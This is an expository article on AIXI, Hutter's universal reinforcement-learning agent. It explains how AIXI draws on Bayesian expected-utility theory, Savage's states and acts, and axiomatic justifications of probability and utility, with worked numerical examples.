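# Sequential Decision Theory and Bayesian Expected-Utility Maximisation in AIXI

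## What AIXI is and what it takes from decision theory

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown environment to maximise its expected total reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. The definition covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could work out, and it specifies the agent's next action for every possible past. The agent averages over all those environments, giving more weight to the ones with shorter programs, and takes the first action of the best plan under that average. No computer can do this exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

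Much of AIXI's definition comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. In particular, it comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which beliefs are probabilities that change with evidence.

### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. The walker controls the act (take it or leave it) but not the state of the world (rain or no rain), and act and state together settle the outcome. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the walker finds it: 5 for staying dry but encumbered, 0 for getting wet, 10 for staying dry with free hands. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome given that act:

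$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella gives $0.6\cdot 5+0.4\cdot 5=5$. Leaving it gives $0.6\cdot 0+0.4\cdot 10=4$. The walker should take it.

The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. Suppose the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. The walker still ranks the outcomes as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has $0.6\cdot 2+0.4\cdot 8=4.4$, so leaving it becomes the better act. Changing the unit or zero point, by multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding the same constant to them all, doesn't change which act is better.

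The 0.6 has to come from somewhere. For a Bayesian it is a degree of belief, and Bayes' rule governs how evidence moves it. Each hypothesis $H_i$ starts with a prior probability $P(H_i)$. Its likelihood $P(D\mid H_i)$ is the probability it gives to the data $D$. The posterior probability, the belief after seeing the data, is

$$P(H_i\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

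Suppose the walker first looks out of the window, and the morning sky is dark before 90% of rainy walks and 30% of dry ones. A dark sky raises the probability of rain from 0.6 to $0.54/(0.54+0.12)\approx 0.82$, so leaving the umbrella is worth only about 1.8, compared with 5 for taking it. A clear sky lowers the probability to $0.06/(0.06+0.28)\approx 0.18$, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.2. Bayes' rule turns the walker's prior into a posterior but doesn't supply the prior, a gap Hutter points out at the start of his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

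### Actions, percepts and value

The walker chooses once, and carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The same course slides also give an example in which nearly the same choice recurs every day. Taking an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while taking sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The best decision each day is the one with the least expected loss for that day, which is the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in eight. In chess, by contrast, a move changes the positions that follow, and the reward comes only at the end of the game, so a player who considered only the next reward would play very badly.

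AIXI faces problems of the chess kind. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes them as a cycle. In cycle $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$. The environment responds with a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Then cycle $t+1$ begins. (Hutter's early papers write $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts.)

The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains all the agent's actions and percepts before cycle $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives an action $\pi(h_{<t})$ for every possible history, including those that never occur. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each percept for every history and action. The product of these probabilities over the first $t$ cycles is $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the probability of the percepts $e_1\ldots e_t$ if the agent performs the actions $a_1\ldots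 a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as conditions, to which the environment assigns no probabilities. Environments are also chronological, so a percept can depend on anything before it but never on a later action.

The value of a policy is the total reward to expect from it, in a given environment and from a given history on:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\mathbf{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\,r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_m\mid h_{<t}\,\right]$$

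Here $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. Value is again expected utility, where the utility is the sum of rewards and the outcomes are whole sequences of percepts. Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite $m$ to ensure that the averages and maxima exist.

The true environment is $\mu$, and AIμ is the agent that is given $\mu$ and maximises $V^\pi_\mu$. The probabilities in $\mu$ can mean either that the world is truly random or that it is deterministic and the agent has only partial information about which deterministic world it is in. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

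Suppose an agent has two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky lever always gives 1 if the world is in state G and always gives 0 if it is in state B. These states define two environments, $\nu_G$ and $\nu_B$, in which the percept is just the reward. Over three cycles, a policy of always pulling the safe lever has value 1.5 in both. A policy that tries the risky lever first, stays with it if the reward is 1 and otherwise switches to the safe lever has value 3 in $\nu_G$ and $0+0.5+0.5=1$ in $\nu_B$. AIμ, which knows the true environment, gets 3 in $\nu_G$ and 1.5 in $\nu_B$. No single policy can do both, because getting 3 in $\nu_G$ requires pulling the risky lever first, and that pull gives no reward in $\nu_B$. An agent that does not know the state therefore needs a way to trade off value in one environment against value in the other. AIXI takes the Bayesian approach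 of weighting each environment by a degree of belief.

### Five sources

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive utilities from a person's preferences among lotteries with given probabilities. They proved that if the preferences obey four axioms, the preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

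Abraham Wald, working mainly in the 1940s, turned statistics into a theory of decisions. A decision rule, for Wald, specifies in advance what to do for each possible body of data, and he judged a rule by its expected loss under each hypothesis about the world. An AIXI-style policy is also such a rule, but its data arrive piece by piece and depend partly on its own actions.

In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that probabilities are given. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather records for the region, but the records do not settle the chance of a storm that day. As the *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Savage's theorem, preferences that satisfy his axioms are enough to determine one probability function and, up to unit and zero point, one utility function. The theorem does not establish which probabilities a person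 ought to start with, so two people with opposite opinions about the storm can both satisfy the axioms.

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, studied decisions made in stages. He observed that comparing every possible sequence of decisions soon becomes hopeless, and instead proposed a principle of optimality, under which the remaining decisions must be optimal from the state the first one led to, whatever that first decision was. So one can solve the last stage first and work backwards. Bellman noted that when outcomes are random, maximising the return itself makes no sense, and the planner has to maximise its average.

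Ray Solomonoff's work, from 1964 on, was about prediction and involved no actions. He gave a prior probability to every computable hypothesis about how a sequence of symbols continues, with more probability for those with shorter programs. He later proved that predictions from this prior converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

### The formula

The Bayesian substitute for an unknown $\mu$ is a mixture. Take a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and give each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture environment $\xi$ as

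$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

With weight ½ on each state of the two-lever world, $\xi$ gives probability ½ to a reward of 1 on the first risky pull. It also gives probability ½ to that reward on both of the first two risky pulls, because both succeed in state G and neither does in the other state. The probability of a second success after a first is therefore $½/½=1$. Conditioning $\xi$ on the history applies Bayes' rule to the weights, so AIXI needs no separate learning rule.

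AIXI is what results when the class contains every computable environment and the weights favour short programs. Hutter writes it in one line. With $e$ for observation and reward together, it reads

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that represents the environment. Given the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$, it outputs percepts. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly the percepts $e_1\ldots e_m$ in response to those actions. That sum is the mixture $\xi$ for this choice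 of prior. The percepts up to $e_{t-1}$ have already happened, so any program that contradicts them drops out of the sum. Every $q$ is deterministic, but this doesn't exclude noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The square bracket holds the rewards from now until the end. To its left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for one cycle. The sums and maximisations alternate in order of time because the agent sees $e_t$ before choosing $a_{t+1}$ and may choose differently for different percepts. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value. A proper conditional expectation would also divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history so far, but Hutter leaves the division out because that total is the same for every action and so cannot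 change which one is best.

AIXI is the policy that maximises $V^\pi_\xi$, whereas AIμ maximises $V^\pi_\mu$. Replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$ in the name AIμ gives AIξ, and AIXI spells out the Greek letter. The formula determines every action once the machine $U$, the sets of actions and percepts, and the lifetime $m$ are chosen.

AIXI is not a practical algorithm because it is only limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is in general no way to tell when they have settled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats this limit on computability as the main difficulty. Hutter constructed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which competes only with agents of program length at most $l$ and computation time at most $t$ per cycle. Its own computation time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$. A much rougher approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play tic-tac-toe,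 Pac-Man and a small form of poker without being given the rules.

### How Hutter describes the combination

Hutter has explained AIXI's origins in the same way since the beginning. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), he wrote that decision theory formally solves the problem of acting rationally when the agent knows the probabilities of the environment, that Solomonoff's universal induction solves the problem of prediction when the agent does not know them, and that his new theory joins the two. He gave examples in a shorter paper that December, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. A backgammon player knows the odds of the dice. A weather forecaster does not know the true distribution, but also cannot influence the weather. In poker, auctions and driving, the agent does not know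 the probabilities and its actions affect what happens, and Hutter offers AIXI for problems like these.

On this account, AIXI takes a great deal from decision theory, and all of it is conventional. The April paper says of the part that deals with a known $\mu$ that there is "nothing remarkable or new here". The 2003 survey relates this part to Bellman's equations by treating each complete history as a state. This choice is unusual because no history occurs twice, but it means Hutter doesn't have to assume that the latest percept contains all the information the agent needs. It also suits the scale he has in mind, since hardly anything would repeat anyway in a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles with $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept.

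Hutter mainly adds the prior. The 2012 overview calls Bayesian statistics and the principle of subjective expected utility incomplete, the former because it leaves the choice of prior open, and presents AIXI as complete. Its list of ingredients runs from Ockham and Epicurus through Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff and Kolmogorov to Bellman. It omits Savage, Wald, von Neumann and Morgenstern, though the 2003 survey cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's book as a source for sequential decision theory. The omission seems fair as a description of how the formula works. Hutter defined AIXI to maximise expected reward and used no axioms about preferences, so any justification for maximising expected reward has to come from outside the construction.

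AIXI is also narrower than Savage's theory, which allows an agent to have any coherent preferences, because AIXI's utility is always a sum of numerical rewards from the environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point and extends AIXI's definition to other utility functions.

Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives the full mathematical treatment of AIXI. Its subtitle, *Sequential Decisions based on Algorithmic Probability*, names the two theories that AIXI combines. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook that teaches the prerequisites at a gentler pace and covers the results of the intervening twenty years.

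## Writing a sequence of decisions as one choice among policies

AIXI acts repeatedly, but the expected-utility formula describes a single choice. The formula still applies if we treat a whole plan, including what to do after each possible percept, as one act. Savage treated plans this way for decisions in general, and Hutter did the same for an agent and its environment in his first definition of AIμ, which he calls the functional form.

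### Savage's table

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates his terms with the example of making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, or waste it.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
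| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

The columns are states of the world, each of which must describe everything relevant to the decision. Each cell holds a consequence, which can be anything that may happen to the person. A row contains all that matters about an act, so Savage defines an act as a function from states to consequences. This means that two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its state.

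The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette of six. Savage handles this by adding states. The egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg would or wouldn't spoil the rest, which makes four columns. He handles later decisions by adding acts. If the omelette is ruined, the cook must find another breakfast, so "break it into the bowl" becomes several rows, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if the omelette is ruined" and "break it into the bowl, and take the family to a restaurant if the omelette is ruined". This turns a chain of decisions into one choice among plans that each cover every contingency.

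### Environments as states, policies as acts

Hutter pictures the agent and its environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The environment's machine computes a function $q$ from action sequences to percept sequences. It is chronological, so the first $t$ percepts depend only on the first $t$ actions. (In AIXI's formula $q$ stood for a program. Here it stands for the function, and two programs that compute the same function count as one $q$.)

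The agent follows a policy $\pi$. In this form, Hutter lets the policy depend only on past percepts instead of whole histories. This is harmless because the policy and the past percepts determine the past actions.

A deterministic policy and a deterministic environment together produce exactly one history. Savage's table therefore has a direct translation:

| Savage | Hutter's functional form |
|---|---|
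| State | Deterministic environment $q$ |
| Act | Policy $\pi$ |
| Consequence | The history that $\pi$ and $q$ produce |
| Utility | The total reward in that history |
| Probability of the state | $\mu(q)$ |

If $V^\pi_q$ is the total reward that $\pi$ collects in $q$, the value of the policy is

$$V^\pi_\mu=\sum_q \mu(q)\,V^\pi_q$$

AIμ is the policy with the highest such value.

The same sum applies when the states are random environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives an equivalent definition of the mixture $\xi$, in which, for any policy, the mixture's distribution over histories is the weighted average of the distributions that the separate environments produce. It follows that $V^\pi_\xi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^\pi_\nu$. Each cell of the table then holds an average instead of a single total, but the weights are used in the same way.

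Although percepts depend on the agent's actions, the state $q$ does not, because $q$ is a function that specifies a response to every action sequence the agent could perform, including those it never performs. The agent's actions determine which of these responses it receives but don't change $q$ itself, so $\mu(q)$ can be the same number in every row of the table.

### Two levers, two rounds

The two-lever example can be extended to two rounds, with a probability of 0.4 that the world is in state G. Each state is one deterministic environment, $q_G$ for state G and $q_B$ for state B. If the agent pulls the safe lever and then the risky one, $q_G$ returns rewards of 0.5 and 1, and $q_B$ returns 0.5 and 0. If it pulls the risky lever twice, $q_G$ returns 1 in both rounds and $q_B$ returns 0 in both.

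There are six policies that differ in what they actually lead to:

| Policy | Total in G | Total in B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe, then risky | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Risky, then risky | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Risky, then risky after a 1 but safe after a 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | **1.1** |
| Risky, then safe after a 1 but risky after a 0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Risky, then safe | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

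The best policy is to try the risky lever and pull it again only if it gives a reward. Its expected total is $0.4\cdot 2+0.6\cdot 0.5=1.1$. Compared with always pulling the safe lever, this policy lowers the expected first-round reward by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, but raises the expected second-round reward by $0.4\cdot 0.5=0.2$. A table of fixed pull sequences would have only four rows and would omit this policy, because its second pull depends on the first reward.

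Strictly speaking, there are more than six policies, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. The first round can end with a safe pull that pays 0.5, a risky pull that pays 1, or a risky pull that pays 0. With two choices for the first pull and two after each of these three histories, there are 16 policies. Many differ only in what they would do after a first pull they never make, and under Savage's rule those count as the same act.

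"Safe, then risky" and "risky, then safe" are separate acts here because the consequences are histories, and the rewards come in a different order. If consequences were only total rewards, the rule would merge these two acts too, since both rows contain 1.5 and 0.5.

Savage's theory includes many acts that no policy can perform. Suppose consequences are just the five possible totals, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. There are then $5^2=25$ functions from the two states to totals, and the policies produce only five of them. One of the other 20 gives 2 in both states, but no sequence of pulls earns 2 in state B. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls such acts incoherent. Another gives 2 in state G and 1 in state B. It is coherent in Schipper's sense, because some sequence of pulls earns the required total in each state, but the agent would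 have to know the state before its first pull. Savage's theorem requires preferences over all 25 functions, whereas Hutter's definition needs values only for the policies because it derives nothing from preferences.

### Chance, ignorance and what would have happened

The 0.4 can represent real chance, if a machine set the risky lever by a random draw before the first round, or ignorance, if the lever is in state B and the agent doesn't know it. The policy table is the same in both cases. Hutter's 2003 survey reserves $\mu$ for real chance and uses the mixture $\xi$ for the agent's beliefs about an unknown environment.

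Chance can also enter in every round. Suppose a lever pays according to a new coin toss at each pull. One can imagine someone making all the tosses in advance, one for each situation in which the agent might pull the lever, and writing down the results. Each complete list of results is a deterministic $q$, and the randomness lies in which list is the actual one. Hutter connects these lists with the percept probabilities of the usual definition by

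$$\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}\mu(q)$$

The probability of some percepts, given some actions, is the total weight of the environments that would return those percepts in response to those actions. In the two-lever example, the probability that two risky pulls both return 1 is the weight of $q_G$, or 0.4. The probability of a 1 followed by a 0 is zero, because neither environment returns that pair.

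With this identification, choosing a whole policy at the start leads to the same actions as choosing each action when its turn comes. Hutter's paper of April 2000 proves this for a short case, with one cycle past and two to go. Hutter fixes a policy and sorts the environments into groups according to the percepts they would return to it. The total reward is the same throughout a group, so only the group's combined weight matters, and by the equation above this weight is a percept probability. He is then left with a maximum over rules that assign a last action to each possible percept. Such a rule can be optimised separately for each percept, so

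$$\max_{a_3(\cdot)}\sum_{e_2}\;=\;\sum_{e_2}\max_{a_3}$$

which also allows the best policy to be computed step by step, without a list of all the policies.

A distribution over $q$ fixes all the percept probabilities, but the percept probabilities do not fix the distribution over $q$. Take a single round with two new levers, left and right, each of which pays 1 with probability ½ and otherwise 0. There are four deterministic environments, one for each way of assigning a reward to each lever. (In Schipper's terms they form the canonical state space, in which a state specifies the consequence of every action.) Here are three ways to distribute the probability:

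| Left would pay, right would pay | Independent | Always alike | Always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| 1, 0 | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 0 | ¼ | ½ | 0 |

The left lever pays in the first two rows, and the right lever pays in the first and third. Each pair of rows adds up to ½ in every column, so both policies are worth 0.5 under all three distributions. The distributions differ only in what the other lever would have paid, which an agent with one pull never observes.

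Someone who hates to miss a win might still care about the difference. A losing pull always means that the other lever would have won if the levers are always opposite, but never if they are always alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in Savage's theory, the description of an outcome has to include what one could have had if that makes the result better or worse. A history in Hutter's sense contains only the actions and percepts that occurred, so AIμ is indifferent among the three distributions.

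The indifference holds only because there is one round. Suppose the agent has two pulls and the levers keep their settings. After a 0 from the left lever, the right lever pays with probability 0 if the levers are always alike, ½ if they are independent and 1 if they are always opposite. The best policy is to switch after a 0 and stay after a 1, which is worth 1, 1.25 and 1.5 respectively. Distributions are interchangeable only if they agree on every percept probability. These three no longer do, so they are different environments for the agent.

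### States that the choice makes more or less likely

The translation into Savage's table fails if someone describes the states badly. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states:

| Act | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

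Not studying has the higher utility in both columns, so the student concludes that she shouldn't study. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. With these probabilities, studying has an expected utility of $0.9\cdot 1-0.1\cdot 8=0.1$, and not studying has $0.2\cdot 5-0.8\cdot 2=-0.6$. Her choice changes the probabilities of the columns, so they were not states.

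She can fix the table by letting the probabilities differ from row to row, as in the calculation above. Percept probabilities given actions have this form. Or she can keep one probability per column and redefine the columns so that each specifies what would happen if she studied and what would happen if she didn't. For example, she might give probability 0.2 to passing either way, 0.7 to passing only if she studies, and 0.1 to failing either way. The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6, and not studying is no longer better in every column. These columns are deterministic environments in Hutter's sense.

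The same mistake is easy to make with the levers. "The agent receives a 1 in the first round" has probability 0.4 if the agent pulls the risky lever and 0 if it pulls the safe one, so this event cannot be a column, but "the risky lever would pay 1" can. One can check a column by seeing whether its probability can be written down before knowing which row the agent will choose.

In ordinary problems the right columns can be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and cares about how long she will live. Lifespan is the natural choice of state, but smoking shortens it, so Savage would need states that describe how her body is disposed to react to smoking. The entry also raises a deeper problem for Savage, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs from her preferences. Setting up the table already requires an assumption about which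 states she considers independent of her acts. This objection doesn't affect Hutter's construction, which takes the probabilities as given and uses the same kind of state for every problem.

Even so, his construction assumes that the agent's choice is no evidence about $q$. The agent's actions cannot cause $q$ to be one function or another, since $q$ already covers all of them, but the assumption may still be false if, say, the environment contains a good prediction of what the agent will do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, identify Savage's theory with the case in which agent and environment are separate, and say that it does not directly apply when a hidden state influences both the action and the percept.

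### How large the table can be

Savage himself doubted that anyone could plan on a large scale. He summed up the choice of a complete plan in the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. A person who followed the first proverb to its extreme would choose one policy now for the rest of their life, considering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. In practice they consider only a small world, with few enough states and acts for the first proverb to work, and he admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing that small world.

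The two-lever example is a small world. With three possible rewards and two rounds, there are $3^6=729$ chronological functions from pulls to rewards, and the example gives all the probability to two of them. AIXI is at the other extreme, since it gives some weight to every computable environment and chooses a policy for its whole life. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites Savage's proverbs to support the view that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and argues that rational decision-making in general needs some other theory.

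Savage objected that making a lifelong plan is beyond human power, and he expressly denied that the trouble was possible regret later on. His objection is right about AIXI as a practical method, and Hutter agrees that no computer can run it. It has less force against AIXI as a definition, because Hutter begins by assuming unlimited computing resources. Savage also worried that in very large worlds, a state such as the entire history of the universe is too vague to define. Hutter's states are precise, because each is a function from sequences of actions to sequences of percepts, but only relative to fixed sets of actions and percepts, which the designer still has to choose.

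## Justifying probabilities and expected utility by axioms

In the two-round lever example, the policy with the highest expected total is to try the risky lever and pull it again only if it gives a reward. An agent that cared only about the worst case would always pull the safe lever, which guarantees a total of at least 1. Both agents can use the same table of totals, so choosing between their rules requires a separate argument. Long-run averages don't provide one, because an agent that chooses a policy for its whole life chooses only once.

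Decision theorists usually argue for expected utility from axioms. They state conditions on preferences that each look reasonable, and prove that an agent that meets all of them acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed known probabilities and derived utilities, while Savage derived both. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, assumed known rewards and derived probabilities, in a form that covers agents like AIXI.

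### Utilities from known probabilities

A lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, gives each outcome a known probability. Write $L\succsim M$ if the agent finds lottery $L$ at least as good as lottery $M$, and $pL+(1-p)N$ for the compound lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $N$. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a modern statement of the four axioms:

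- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, $L\succsim M$ or $M\succsim L$.
- **Transitivity.** If $L\succsim M$ and $M\succsim N$, then $L\succsim N$.
- **Independence.** For any $p>0$, $pL+(1-p)N\succsim pM+(1-p)N$ exactly when $L\succsim M$.
- **Continuity.** If $L\succsim M\succsim N$, then for some $p$ the agent is indifferent between $M$ and $pL+(1-p)N$.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. This function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

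Independence is the axiom closest to the expected-utility formula. In that formula, each outcome adds its own term to the sum, whatever the other terms are. Independence likewise requires that a part $N$ shared by two options make no difference to how they compare.

Continuity ensures that a single number can represent the utility of each outcome. Suppose that any chance of a fatal accident, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Then no mixture of a very good safe outcome and the accident is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, as continuity requires, because the mixture is worse unless the accident has probability zero, in which case it is better. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still maximise an expected utility, but that the utility may be a list of numbers, which the agent compares entry by entry, like words in a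 dictionary. AIXI's reward is a single number, so AIXI cannot give safety such absolute priority.

For AIμ, which knows the probabilities, the outcomes are histories. If its preferences among lotteries over histories satisfy the four axioms, it maximises the expected value of some function of the history. The axioms don't imply that this function is a sum of rewards. Showing that requires further axioms about time. The four axioms also don't help an agent that starts without probabilities.

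### Savage's postulates

Savage started from preferences among acts, his functions from states to consequences. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, work through his seven postulates, which in plain words are these:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive |
| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, those shared consequences don't affect the choice between them |
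| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred doesn't change which consequences are better (except for events the agent treats as irrelevant) |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize |
| P5 | Some consequence is better than some other |
| P6 | The states divide into pieces so small that changing an act on one piece never reverses a strict preference |
| P7 | An act is at least as good as another if each of its consequences is at least as good as the whole of the other act |

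P2 is usually called the sure-thing principle. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Pawitan and Lee object that this example has only two acts, whereas P2 compares four. They instead use a race between horses A, B and C. Someone prefers a $100 bet on A to a $100 bet on B. If both bets also pay $100 when C wins, P2 requires the same preference, because the change adds the same payoff to each bet. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, trace the mismatch between Savage's example and P2 to his presentation of the principle as an informal idea to motivate both P2 and P3.

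P3 and P4 separate belief from value. If the bettor would also choose A over B for $200, or for any other prize, we can infer that the bettor thinks A is more likely to win. But if $100 were worth more to the bettor in a world where A wins, the bettor might choose A for that reason alone.

Savage derived from the seven postulates a unique probability and a bounded utility whose expectation ranks all acts. The probability is finitely additive, so the probability that one of two exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for an infinite list of exclusive events. It is also non-atomic, so every event of positive probability contains events of every smaller probability.

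Both properties fit AIXI badly. AIXI's prior gives a positive weight to each environment in a countable class. If the environments are the states, a single environment can't be split into parts of smaller weight, so P6 fails. Adding an infinite sequence of irrelevant coin tosses to the description of each state avoids this problem. AIXI's mixture is also an infinite sum, which needs countable additivity, the version of the addition rule that covers infinite lists. Villegas obtained it in 1964 by adding a continuity condition to Savage's postulates.

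### Probabilities from accepted and rejected contracts

Sunehag and Hutter's derivation does not need endlessly divisible states because it starts with numerical rewards. It develops an idea of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s treated a person's probabilities as the betting odds the person considers fair.

Suppose one of $m$ events will happen. A contract is a vector $x=(x_1,\ldots,x_m)$, and an agent that accepts it receives the reward $x_i$, which may be negative, if event $i$ happens. An agent that rejects it receives 0. The agent must have a view on every vector of real numbers. Sunehag and Hutter call it rational if it meets four conditions:

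- **Completeness.** Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
- **Symmetry.** A contract $x$ is acceptable exactly when $-x$ is rejectable.
- **Combination.** If $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, so is $\lambda x+\gamma y$ for any $\lambda,\gamma\ge 0$.
- **No sure loss.** A contract with no negative reward is acceptable, and a contract with only negative rewards is not.

Take the two-lever world, and write a contract as (reward in state G, reward in state B). If $p$ is the probability of G, then (2, −1) has the expectation $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$, so an agent that accepts it acts as if $p$ were at least ⅓. Five answers from one agent are enough to fix $p$:

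| Contract | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | Accept | $p\ge 1/3$ |
| (1, −1) | Reject | $p\le 1/2$ |
| (5, −3) | Accept | $p\ge 3/8$ |
| (4, −3) | Reject | $p\le 3/7$ |
| (3, −2) | Either | $p=2/5$ |

No probability fits an agent that accepts both (1, −2) and (−2, 1), since the first answer requires $p\ge 2/3$ and the second $p\le 1/3$. The conditions also exclude this agent, because by combination it would have to accept the sum, (−1, −1), which is a loss in either state.

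On a graph with the reward in G on the horizontal axis and the reward in B on the vertical axis, the acceptable contracts fill the half-plane above the line through the origin and (3, −2). The vector (2, 3) is perpendicular to this line, and scaling it so that its entries add up to 1 gives (0.4, 0.6), the probabilities of G and B.

The general proof has the same shape. Let $Z$ be the set of acceptable contracts. By symmetry, the rejectable ones form the mirror image $-Z$, and by combination both sets are convex cones: they contain every sum and every positive multiple of their members. Suppose some contract lay in the interior of both. Then its negative would too, and so would the origin, which lies halfway between them. $Z$ would contain a small ball around the origin and hence, by taking multiples, every contract, including the sure losses. So the interiors don't overlap, and the Hahn–Banach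 theorem supplies a flat surface through the origin, a hyperplane, that separates them. Completeness leaves no gap between the two sets, so $Z$ takes up everything on one side. The vector at right angles to the hyperplane gives the probabilities $p_i$. None of them is negative, because the agent accepts every contract without a negative reward. The result is

$$\Bigl\{x:\sum_i p_ix_i>0\Bigr\}\subseteq Z\subseteq\Bigl\{x:\sum_i p_ix_i\ge 0\Bigr\}$$

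and the $p_i$ are unique once they add up to 1. Only contracts with an expectation of exactly zero remain open.

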